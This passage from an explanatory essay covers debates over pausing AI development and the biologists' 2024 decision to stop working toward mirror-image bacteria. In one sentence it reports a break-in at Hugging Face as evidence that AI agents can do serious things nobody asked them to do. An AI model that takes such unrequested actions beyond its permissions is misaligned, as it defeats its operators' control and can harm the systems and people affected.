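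Others think slowing down is not enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Amodei considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable" because he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first and believes people can build it safely. Mowshowitz replies that the concern about authoritarian states disappears if every country stops, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause on that condition.

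A more basic objection, which Becker had also made, is that the whole discussion is speculation and makes the industry's products seem more important than they are. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, adds that it distracts people from the harm AI already does. Anthropic had a reason to seem important in November 2026, because it had just raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public. Yet a company that only wanted publicity could have published the essay without delaying its model. The break-in at Hugging Face was also real, and it is good evidence that AI agents can do serious things nobody asked them to do, though weak evidence that they could kill everyone.

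### The biologists who stopped

While AI companies were explaining why they could not stop alone, a group of biologists gave up on making a mirror-image bacterium, a goal some of them had been working towards. Many of the molecules of life can come in left-handed and right-handed forms, but living things use only one form of each. Proteins, for example, consist of left-handed building blocks. A mirror-image bacterium would have all its molecules reversed. Some scientists had hoped to make one, both out of curiosity and because mirror-image molecules might make long-lasting medicines.

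Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota was one of them, but changed course after studying the risks with specialists in immunity and ecology. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, and might not respond properly to mirror-image ones. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check probably could not attack a mirror bacterium. If it found enough to eat, it might spread through the environment and infect people, animals and plants.

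*Wired* had raised the danger of mirror bacteria in 2010, with little effect. In December 2024 Adamala and 37 others, including two Nobel laureates, published a warning in *Science* with a technical report of about 300 pages. They asked scientists not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for the work, unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. They thought such an organism was at least ten years away. Publishing risked giving somebody the idea, but the idea was already public, and researchers who did not know of the danger might have kept working towards creating one.

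The biologists did not claim that mirror bacteria would certainly kill everyone. They inferred much of their case from how immune systems treat individual molecules, and nobody can test it on a living mirror bacterium without first making one. They argued that this uncertainty was a reason to stop early, since people probably could not remove the organism once it had spread.

Biologists could stop working toward mirror bacteria much more easily than AI companies could stop developing AI. Only a few laboratories were working in the field, nobody was selling a product, and medicines made from mirror-image molecules do not require a living mirror cell. The race argument also did not apply, because one team's mirror bacterium would not protect anyone from another's.

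Scientists discussed the warning at meetings in California, Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee made a nonbinding recommendation for a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. Researchers still disagree about where the work should stop. Some would stop well before a living cell, so that nobody could complete the last steps quickly, while others fear that an early limit would end useful work on medicines.
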